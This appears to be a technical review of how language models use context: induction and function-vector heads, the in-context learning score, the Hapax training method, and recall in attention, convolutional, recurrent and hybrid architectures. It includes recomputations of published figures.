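The 500th token is near the end of their 512-token texts. By the 50th, the language and type of document are already clear, so the score excludes what a model gains by identifying them. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the same formula but call it the token-loss difference. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the loss at the 50th token with the mean loss over the first 50, and plot absolute values. Their numbers are not comparable with the others,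 because that mean includes the high losses on the first few tokens, where a model has almost no context.

A token-level gap compares two models at one position, whereas the score compares two positions in one model. A change in score between an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B is therefore a difference of differences:

$$S_B - S_A = (\bar{L}^B_{50} - \bar{L}^B_{500}) - (\bar{L}^A_{50} - \bar{L}^A_{500}) = \bar\Delta_{500} - \bar\Delta_{50}.$$

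Here $\bar\Delta_{500}$ is the mean gap between the checkpoints at the 500th token, positive if B is better. The score rises only if B gained more at the 500th token than at the 50th. With invented losses in nats:

| Checkpoint | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| B, better than A by the same amount at both | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| C, better than A mainly at token 50 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
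| D, worse than A at token 50 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 0.60 |

B is much better than A but has the same score. D is the worst of the four and has the highest.

The text itself also contributes to the score. Each expected loss is the entropy of the text at that position plus the model's divergence from the true distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = (H_{50} - H_{500}) + (D_{50} - D_{500}).$$

A perfect model would have no divergence from the true distribution at the 50th or 500th token, so its score would be the fall in entropy between them. An imperfect model can score higher if its predictions diverge more from the true distribution at the 50th token than at the 500th, so a higher score isn't always better.

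### Nearly the same score at every size

Olsson and colleagues measured a score of under 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats after it. The later score was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the 500th token a probability about 1.49 times as high, in geometric mean, as the one it gives the 50th.

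The large models still predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage over the small models arose within the first ten tokens, and the gap then stayed roughly constant. A gap that is equal at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels in the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain more information about the world and so need less from the text.

The models also differed only slightly when the researchers compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier ones, so the choice of positions doesn't explain the result. Around the 100th token, loss even fell a little faster in small models than in large ones, perhaps because the small models were only then picking up what the large ones had picked up much earlier.

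A constant score across model sizes does not mean that the models use context equally well. A model that recognises a legal contract from its first ten tokens is using context well, but this lowers its loss at both the 50th and 500th tokens and leaves the score unchanged. Reducing loss by the same 0.4 nats may also be harder for a large model, which starts from a lower loss.

The score can rise even when researchers damage a model. In small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads seemed to increase it. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from what it learned in training or from the context. Suppose a text keeps mentioning the capital of France. Early on, the model has to predict " Paris" from what it learned in training, but by the 500th token it can copy the name from the context. If removing a head that helps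 retrieve the fact raises the loss on " Paris" by 1 nat early in the text and by 0.2 nats later, the score on such tokens rises by 0.8 nats, although the model's predictions are worse at both positions.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning and usually measure by accuracy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should continue with "Cairo". Literal copying cannot produce "Cairo" because the word is not in the prompt.

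Yin and Steinhardt asked which heads few-shot learning depends on. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To score a head as a function-vector head, they

1. ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged the head's output;
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task;
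3. replaced the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

They did this in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads had no members in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

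The researchers then ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads.

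Some of that harm could have come from removing heads that do both jobs. So in a second round, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

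By contrast, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

One can defend Olsson and colleagues' claim about the in-context learning score because they defined in-context learning by loss at different positions, and few-shot accuracy measures something else. They acknowledged this difference and noted that their definition does not isolate specific behaviours. One measure can easily change without the other, since ordinary text is full of repeated names but has few lists of worked examples. A head that helps only with such lists would hardly change the mean loss at the 500th token. The score is therefore poor evidence about few-shot learning.

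The comparison between the two kinds of head isn't entirely even. Yin and Steinhardt picked function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, but picked induction heads only for where they attend on random tokens. Testing on new tasks guards against heads that suit particular tasks, but the selection still favours heads that help with few-shot tasks in general. Because they did not ablate heads that rank high on both scores in the second round, that round cannot show whether the induction behaviour of those heads contributes to accuracy.

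Induction heads matter for some learning from context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that learn to predict synthetic token sequences as they read them. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

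Induction heads might also be needed during training even if the finished model can do without them. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads emerged. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the other direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

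### Training without the tokens that copying predicts

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models must first learn to copy before they can learn from few-shot examples. Its training method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if the same token followed the same predecessor earlier in the context. The model still receives these tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax dropped 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

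At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether this was just the effect of less training signal, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps and dropped the same number of tokens at random. At 5,000 steps, the third model continued 93.5% of the sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

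Validation losses at the same step were 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the model with random dropping and 3.76 for the Hapax model. The gap between the Hapax and ordinary models is 1.09 nats. If the whole gap came from tokens that copying could predict, and these made up 31.7% of the validation text, the mean gap on those tokens would be about 3.4 nats.

A gap this large suggests that the Hapax model actively lowers the probability of repeats instead of just failing to copy. When a token recurs, Hapax counts the next token in the loss only if it differs from every token that followed an earlier occurrence. Copying is therefore always wrong on the tokens that count, so training rewards the model for making repeats less likely. In line with this explanation, of the ten heads in the Hapax model that attend most strongly to the token an induction head would copy, six lowered that token's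 probability, compared with two in the ordinary model. Only one head in the Hapax model ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, while 12 of 128 did in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks in which the model has to produce an answer rather than select one from the prompt. They also ran a version in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question:

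| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Eight translation tasks, either version | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Four linguistic tasks, standard prompts | 30.3% | 39.8% |

Few-shot ability appeared at similar points in training in both models.

The second row probably makes the Hapax model look better than it is. When a task has only a few possible answers, keeping the right one out of the examples leaves only wrong ones to copy, so a model that avoids repeats has an advantage. In sentiment classification, doing this lowered the ordinary model's score from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the Hapax model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. The translation and linguistic tasks, such as putting a verb in the past tense, are a better test, because keeping the right answer out of the examples made almost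 no difference to either model. The Hapax model did better on both groups, though neither model could translate well.

A stricter version of Hapax also dropped tokens that copying could predict from near-matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It left out 52.5% of all tokens and did worse than ordinary training on average, scoring 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% when the examples excluded the right answer. Şahin and colleagues regard this version as a stress test because it also removes useful training unrelated to copying.

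These results count against the idea that few-shot learning needs a sudden phase change and many strong induction heads. They don't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, since the Hapax model still had some heads with an induction-like attention pattern. Function-vector heads also formed in this model and contributed to its few-shot accuracy. The main comparison uses one run of each kind, but two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

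The in-context learning score behaved differently from few-shot accuracy. It improved suddenly early in the ordinary model's training, as it had in the models of Olsson and colleagues, but got worse over the Hapax model's training. Şahin and colleagues recomputed the score on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score showed no sudden improvement, and the two models' scores did not differ significantly.

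A little arithmetic shows how copying alone can produce the jump. Let $f_{50}$ and $f_{500}$ be the fractions of tokens at the two positions that copying could predict. The second is larger because more text precedes the 500th token. If induction heads lower the loss on such tokens by $g$ nats, and we ignore the cost of wrong copies, then the score rises by

$$(f_{500} - f_{50})\,g.$$

Suppose 10% of tokens are copyable at one position and 30% at the other, and the gain on each copyable token is 2 nats at both positions. If the model's predictions of all other tokens are unchanged, the score rises by 0.4.

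### Training examples that promote induction heads

Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead of the loss. They looked for the training samples that contribute most to induction heads by using influence functions, which estimate how giving a sample more weight in training would change some measured quantity. That quantity is usually the loss on a test example. They replaced it with a measure $f$ of a head's induction behaviour, and considered only the head's own weights $\theta_h$:

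$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f.$$

The first gradient gives the direction in which training on sample $z$ would move the weights, up to sign. The last gradient gives the direction in which induction behaviour changes fastest. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss and adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX files and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when induction heads emerge. Removing the influence of these samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating the samples made them form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The models eventually reached similar induction scores either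 way, so the samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

The in-context learning score on Wikipedia text changed along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link between induction heads and in-context learning. It's good evidence that repetitive data drives both, but the intervention acts on the data, and removing repetitive text reduces the training signal for every copying mechanism. We would also expect this result if the score mostly measures copying. It doesn't conflict with the Hapax result, which concerns few-shot accuracy.

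### Copying tokens and copying words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. The study used Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

To test for the second kind, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output when the model was about to repeat the word and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. To test for token copying, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

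The two rankings had few top heads in common. Token-copying heads tend to attend to the token that comes next, and concept-copying heads to the last token of the word that comes next. The researchers then ablated each kind in turn and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform. In Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | largely unaffected |
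| Copy English words | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | much worse |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token-copying heads from Pythia-6.9b had less clear effects. With 32 token-copying heads removed, models that should have repeated a sentence word for word often paraphrased it. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

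The middle row of the table matters most for reading token losses. If a checkpoint gets better at predicting the later tokens of a repeated name, as happened with "The Dursleys", either route could have produced the gain. Removing one kind of head might have no effect because the other still works. Repeated random tokens distinguish the two routes much better because they have no meaning to copy. Translated words are also useful because they repeat a meaning without repeating the tokens, but a slice that includes only exact repeats would leave them out.

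### The same token with more and less context

The in-context learning score compares the losses on different tokens, since the 50th and 500th tokens of a text are rarely the same word. An alternative is to have one model predict each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part. The gain from distant text on token $i$ is then

$$G_i = \ell_i^{\text{short}} - \ell_i^{\text{long}}.$$

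This has the same form as a token-level gap between two models. The entropy of the text cancels in expectation, unlike in the score.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) applied this idea to three long-context models, repeatedly doubling the available text from about 2,000 tokens. In almost all settings, each doubling lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens, and the loss always fell on more tokens than it rose on. The benefit therefore seems widespread, but an improvement of 0.001 nats counts the same as one of 3 nats in these figures.

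LongPPL, a measure that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, considers only the large gains. As *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) sets out the rule, a reference model selects a token if

$$G_i > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_i^{\text{long}} < 2.$$

The first condition means that distant text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable, and the second means that the token's probability with the full text is above 0.135. LongPPL is the evaluated model's perplexity on these tokens alone. In that paper, the reference model was Qwen3-8B and the short context ranged from 4,096 to 5,119 tokens. In a sample of 50 government reports, 3,920 tokens met both conditions, and one report had none.

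*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applies the same kind of selection to 10,000 such documents and selects 1.42% of the tokens. Even if a model's loss rose by 2 nats on each of them, its mean loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.028 nats. Alongside LongPPL, the paper reports ShortPPL, which covers the 25.20% of tokens that the reference model predicts well with the full text but slightly better with only the nearby text. Reporting both shows whether a model gets better at using distant text but worse at using nearby text.

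The number of selected tokens ranges from 6 to 7,127 per document, so the paper pools the tokens of all documents before averaging. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) finds that LongPPL is often unstable on documents with fewer than ten selected tokens, and skips those documents.

LongPPL also depends on what the reference model can do. If the reference model fails to use a clue 10,000 tokens back, the token that depends on it won't be selected, even if the model under evaluation predicts that token easily. Selection also doesn't show how the reference model used the distant text. It might have copied a name, translated a term or kept track of who holds which office. A first step towards telling these apart would be to separate the selected tokens that complete a token pair that appeared earlier in the document from the rest.

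## Attention against gated convolutions on repeated word pairs

Induction heads rely on attention, so a language model without attention must copy some other way or not at all. Several groups have built such models because attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, and some come close to transformers in average loss. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) attributes an average of 82% of the remaining gap to tokens that complete a word pair from earlier in the text, which make up only 6.4% of all tokens.

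### Two ways of mixing a text

The weighted mixture that an attention head brings to position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $v_j$ is what the head reads from position $j$. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from matching queries with keys, so the positions the head reads from depend on the text. If "Mrs" last occurred 40 tokens ago in one text and 400 tokens ago in another, the same head can find it in both. The drawback is that the model compares every position with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

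A convolution weights earlier positions only by their distance:

$$y_i = \sum_{m \ge 0} h_m \odot u_{i-m} .$$

Here $u_{i-m}$ is the list of numbers $m$ positions back, $h_m$ is a list of weights for that distance, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. Training sets the weights, which are then the same at every position of every text. A filter that uses the token 40 positions before the second "Mrs" also uses the token 40 positions before every other word. The advantage of fixed weights is that the computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

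A gated convolution also multiplies its result, number by number, by a transformed copy of the input. The gate lets the current token influence what passes through, but not how far back the filter looks. Arora and colleagues tested three gated convolutions, called H3, Hyena and RWKV, and a long convolution with no gate. (RWKV usually counts as a recurrent network, but one can rewrite its layer as a convolution whose weights shrink exponentially with distance.)

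Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023), in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, describe the difference as one of order. Attention compares tokens and then moves information from the position that matched, whereas a convolution has to bring every earlier token that might match to the current position before comparing them.

### Which tokens count as recall

Raw text has no labels for the predictions that require recall, so Arora and colleagues used a simple rule. They counted a token as an associative-recall hit if it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the text and that occurred at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens. They applied the rule to more than 10 million tokens of validation text.

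The cutoff is needed because a model can predict many repeated pairs without using their earlier occurrence in the text. It may have learned in training that "Obama" follows "Barack", or that "the" often follows "of". Including such tokens would mix recall from the text with knowledge stored in the weights.

The researchers also plotted loss against the pair's frequency in training, separately for pairs that had and had not occurred earlier in the text. The gap was large for repeated pairs that were rare in training, but there was virtually none for common repeated pairs or for pairs new to the text. This counts against the idea that gated convolutions are just worse at rare word pairs, because then they should also fall behind on rare pairs that are new to the text.

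The gap also grows as memorisation becomes less likely. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity was 1.85 points higher than attention's on the whole slice, and 12.0 points higher on repeated pairs that occurred only once in training. RWKV's was higher by 1.84 and 13.2 points.

In one validation text, the name of a bistro, "Maison Bergey", recurs after more than 700 tokens. After the second "Ber", attention predicts "gey" and RWKV predicts "nd". In another text, about a game called "SubSpace", attention and Hyena both complete the name when the previous mention is close, but only attention does so after a gap of more than 1,500 tokens. Most hits, however, fall within 100 tokens of the pair's previous occurrence.

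This slice contains only exact repeats, so it misses recall by meaning, as when a synonym replaces one of the words. It also includes only positions where copying would have been right, so it measures the benefit of copying but not the higher loss that wrong copies cause on other tokens.

### Seventeen models

Arora and colleagues trained 17 models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained all five architectures at about 70, 150 and 360 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, then attention and Hyena at 1.4 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. All models used the same training software, tokenizer and data order.

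At the three smaller sizes, the best gated convolution's perplexity was 2.14, 0.59 and 0.35 points higher than attention's. The table gives perplexities for two of these sizes, and its last column recomputes each share from the perplexities.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | All tokens | Recall hits | Other tokens | Printed share | Recomputed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – | – |
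| Long convolution | 128 | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40.1% | 40% |
| H3 | 168 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% | 88% |
| Hyena | 158 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% | 113% |
| RWKV | 169 | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% | 122% |
| Attention | 360 | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – | – |
| Long convolution | 360 | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 | 40.5% | 40% |
| H3 | 357 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 65.8% | 65% |
| Hyena | 358 | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98.2% | 71% |
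| RWKV | 351 | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% | 126% |

Recall hits are among the easiest tokens for attention models to predict. The larger attention model had a perplexity of 1.98 on them, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.51. For the smaller long convolution model, they were harder than other tokens, because rare pairs are hard to predict for a model that can't look them up.

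The long convolutions also show why a weakness's share of the total gap is a poor measure of its severity. The smaller one has the largest gap on recall hits in the table, 2.47 nats. But only 40% of its total gap falls on those tokens, because it is also much worse than attention on everything else.

### Recomputing the shares

For the 168-million-parameter H3, the losses on recall hits are 1.91 nats for H3 and 0.77 for attention, so the slice contributes

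$$0.064 \times (1.91 - 0.77) = 0.073 \text{ nats}.$$

The overall gap is $\ln 12.06 - \ln 11.01 = 0.091$ nats, which makes the share 80%. The printed figure is 88.4%.

Most of this difference seems to come from the size of the slice. A model's overall loss is the weighted mean of its losses on the two slices, so the fraction of recall hits can be calculated from each row of the table. In almost every row, that fraction is 7.0%, not 6.4%. Using 7.0% gives H3 a share of 88%. For the other models with printed shares below 100%, the recomputed shares also match the printed ones to within about a point, with one exception.

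The exception is the 358-million-parameter Hyena. At 6.4%, the slice contributes $0.064 \times (1.34 - 0.68) = 0.042$ nats of an overall gap of 0.065, or about two thirds. At 7.0%, its share rises to 71%, still far below the printed 98.2%. The row is also internally inconsistent, because its three perplexities imply a slice of 6.3%. Changing any one of them to restore consistency gives a share between roughly 70% and 85%. The 2024 conference version of *Zoology* prints the same perplexities and the same 98.2%.

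Arora and colleagues cap the share at 100% when the slice contributes more than the whole gap, which is why some shares are exactly 100%. The 351-million-parameter RWKV was slightly better than attention on other tokens, with a perplexity of 10.51 against 10.62, so its uncapped share is 126%. RWKV may do better on those tokens partly because it makes fewer wrong copies, since the slicing rule assigns the loss from wrong copies to those tokens.

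The headline of 82% is the mean of nine printed shares, for three gated convolutions at each of the three smaller sizes. Several other reasonable calculations are possible:

| Calculation | Share on recall hits |
|---|---|
| Mean of the nine printed shares | 82% |
| Same, with 71% for the larger Hyena | 79% |
| Mean of recomputed shares, without the cap | 85% |
| Sum of the nine contributions divided by the sum of the nine gaps | 73% |

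The last figure is lower because it gives more weight to the 70-million-parameter models, which have the largest gaps and printed shares of only 58 to 63%. *Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models*, a workshop precursor with 14 models, reports a mean of 76%. All of these figures support the claim that most of the gap falls on recall hits at these sizes, but they vary too much to treat 82% as accurate to the percentage point.

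At 1.4 billion parameters, recall hits account for only 40.3% of the gap between Hyena and attention. Hyena's perplexity is 3.43 on recall hits, against 1.91 for attention, and 11.01 on other tokens, against 9.86. The claim that recall explains most of the gap therefore does not hold for the largest pair of models trained.

The recall weakness persists at that size. The 70-million-parameter attention model has a perplexity of 2.41 on recall hits, a full point lower than the Hyena model with 20 times as many parameters and five times as much training data. Over all tokens, the Hyena model has the lower perplexity, 9.65 against 12.99. However, the perplexities of the 1.4-billion-parameter models imply that recall hits make up about 11% of tokens, so the two models' recall figures may not cover the same positions.

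The share of the gap attributed to recall hits becomes unstable when two models are nearly tied. For example, a 358-million-parameter variant of Hyena with several filters per layer has an overall perplexity of 9.48, against 9.44 for attention, a gap of only 0.004 nats. Its perplexity on recall hits is 2.78, against 1.98 for attention, which contributes 0.024 nats to the overall gap. The printed share is capped at 100%, but the uncapped share is over 500%.

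### A task with many lookups

The finding was surprising because gated convolutions had already solved synthetic tests of associative recall. In those tests, a model read pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then had to give the partner of one letter. The query always came at the same position in the input, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. In real text, a model has to do many lookups at different distances, with a vocabulary much larger than its width (the number of values it keeps for each token).

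Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall. Whenever a token has occurred before, the model has to output the token that followed it. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the correct outputs for the queries "A, C, F, E, B" are "4, 6, 1, 2, 3". The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, and the distances between a pair and its query follow a distribution modelled on real text.

Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every sequence length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. Two-layer gated convolution models reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

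Eyuboglu and colleagues explain this with a solution one can build by hand. The first layer gives each distance its own filter, so that copies of all earlier tokens arrive at the current position. The gate and the MLP compare these copies with the current token and mark the one that matches. The second layer retrieves the token just after the match. This works, but each position must hold a copy of the entire sequence, so the model's width has to grow with the sequence length.

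The theory supports this explanation less firmly than the experiments do. Arora and colleagues define BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution that can simulate the others, and prove that it can solve the task with a number of parameters roughly proportional to $N \log c$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $c$ the vocabulary size. They also prove that the number of parameters attention needs does not depend on $N$. The BaseConv theorem gives only an upper bound, so a smaller model might also work, and its construction uses more layers as the sequence gets longer. The claim that width must grow in proportion to sequence length rests on the experiments with two-layer models.

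They do prove a lower bound on the memory RetNet needs for recall. RetNet is a recurrent model that carries forward a $d \times d$ grid of numbers, where $d$ is its width. Suppose Alice has a string of $N$ bits and may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name whichever bit he is asked for. Alice's message needs on the order of $N$ bits. If RetNet could solve recall with less memory, Alice could feed it her string as key–value pairs and send Bob its state, and he could look up any bit using too short a message. So RetNet needs memory proportional to the number of pairs, at least for $d \le \sqrt{N}$.

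The researchers also compared two finished models with about 7 billion parameters, RWKV-Raven and Llama 2, on sequences of 1,024 tokens with 16 to 256 random pairs. RWKV's perplexity on the answers rose with the number of pairs, while Llama 2's stayed flat. The two models differ in training as well as architecture, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the matched runs.

### Adding attention where a token recurs

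If gated convolutions fall behind because they can't look up earlier tokens efficiently, then adding a lookup where one might help should close the gap. Arora and colleagues tested this prediction by replacing three layers of BaseConv with attention layers that acted only at selected positions. In the programmatic version, these were the positions whose current token had already occurred in the text. In the learned version, the model chose the positions itself, and a control version chose them at random. The perplexities on the Pile were:

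| Model | About 150M: all tokens | About 150M: recall hits | About 360M: all tokens | About 360M: recall hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseConv | 12.90 | 8.68 | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With random selection | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| With learned selection | 11.06 | 3.20 | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| With programmatic selection | 11.06 | 2.70 | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| With attention everywhere in the three layers | 9.57 | 2.01 | 8.59 | 1.95 |
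| Attention only | 11.01 | 2.16 | 9.44 | 1.98 |

At both sizes, programmatic selection closed about 85% of the loss gap on recall hits. Random selection closed 35% at the smaller size. At the larger size, adding randomly selected attention made the model worse than having no attention. That suggests some other problem with the run, so the comparison at the smaller size is more useful.

This is stronger evidence than the slicing alone. The token losses suggested a missing operation, and supplying it reduced the loss on the tokens it was expected to help. But the repair also helped tokens outside the slice. At the larger size, recall hits account for a little under half of the overall improvement from programmatic selection. Perplexity on other tokens fell from 11.52 to 10.50, slightly better than the attention-only model.

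One likely reason is that the selection rule covers far more than rare pairs. Commas and words like "the" have almost always occurred before, and an attention layer can do more at those tokens than retrieve what came next. The experiment therefore shows that attention at repeated tokens is enough to close most of the gap, but not that the added layers work only by recall. A more specific modification would only retrieve the token that followed the previous occurrence.

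### Recall in recurrent models since 2023

Later recurrent models are not restricted to fixed filters, because the input controls what they write into their state, a memory of fixed size. They include Mamba, a state space model, and Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. Arora et al. (2024), in *Simple Linear Attention Language Models Balance the Recall-Throughput Tradeoff*, trained Based models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Based matched Mamba in perplexity but was 10.36 points more accurate on tasks that depend heavily on recall. As with the variant of Hyena, models with nearly equal average losses differed greatly in recall.

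Models can also be similarly good at recall for different reasons. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on lists of 32 pairs followed by one query. At a width of 256, attention gave the right answer a probability of 100%, Based 98.5%, Mamba 90.3% and Hyena 29.9%.

Replacing the queried key in the list with another token made the models fail. Restoring the original information at a single position between the two layers then showed how the models normally find the answer. In attention and Based, restoring it at the value was enough to recover the answer, as expected from an induction head, which needs each value to carry a record of the key before it. In Mamba, restoring it at the query worked but restoring it at the value didn't, so the first layer had already completed the lookup.

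In further tests, the researchers traced Mamba's ability to a short convolution inside each layer, which normally combines a token with the three before it. When they shortened the convolution to cover only the current token, Mamba failed the task. They conclude that Mamba performs a form of induction within a single layer. A slice of recall hits could show that Mamba and Based both predict repeated pairs well, but not that they do the lookup in different places.

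The memory limit remains. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a sufficient state size that grows linearly with the number of facts and logarithmically with the vocabulary size. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention becomes more accurate as its state grows, and longer lists of pairs need a larger state. Full attention is at least 99.9% accurate in every setting.

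*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) separates this limit from what models learn in practice. When linear-attention models were trained directly on recall, the number of pairs they could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to the size of their state. Changing the number of parameters at a fixed state size made comparatively little difference. Ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce the same ability. A recurrent model's higher loss on repeated pairs can therefore mean that its state is too small or that it never learned to use its state. Token losses on ordinary text do not distinguish these explanations, but training the same architecture directly on recall can.

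## A transformer against a hybrid model, token by token

Many recent language models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones but keep a few. These hybrids can still look up earlier text, and some have a lower average loss than transformers of the same size. Li and Merrill asked which tokens account for the lower loss. They compared two models from the Allen Institute for AI, the transformer Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, and checked whether the hybrid improves most on the predictions where recurrent layers have a theoretical advantage.

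### Recurrent layers and state tracking

Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, whose fixed-size state $S_t$ is a grid of numbers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t .$$

The layer stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$ and reads from the state with the query $q_t$. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down everything already in the state. The number $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, changes only what the layer had already stored under $k_t$, multiplying it by $1-2\beta_t$. A $\beta_t$ of 0.5 therefore erases the old value, and a higher one reverses its sign.

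Reversing a sign is useful because it lets the layer swap two stored items. If $k_t = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta_t$ approaches 1, then

$$I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges the two columns of the state.

Swaps are a simple case of state tracking, the task of applying a series of updates in order and reporting the result. In the Python line `a, b, c = 1, 2, 3; a, c = c, a; assert a == 3`, the final `3` depends on the swap. A recurrent layer can apply updates one at a time as it reads. Attention combines all earlier positions at once and is not fully sensitive to their order. A transformer could apply one update per layer, but it has a fixed number of layers. If a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the hardest state-tracking problems at every length.

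Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness, because their fixed-size state limits recall. A hybrid can both track state and recall earlier tokens, and it can combine the two abilities. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can track swaps among a set of pointers and then look up the list entry that one of them points to. Under the same conjecture, neither kind of layer can do this alone.

They also trained small models on these tasks. The recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect with up to 128 updates to track, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Removing the factor of 2 that allows sign reversal lowered the hybrid's accuracy at 128 updates to 36% (guessing gives 20%). The transformer and the hybrid made almost no errors when looking up one bit in a list of 128, while the recurrent model reached 68% accuracy (guessing gives 50%).

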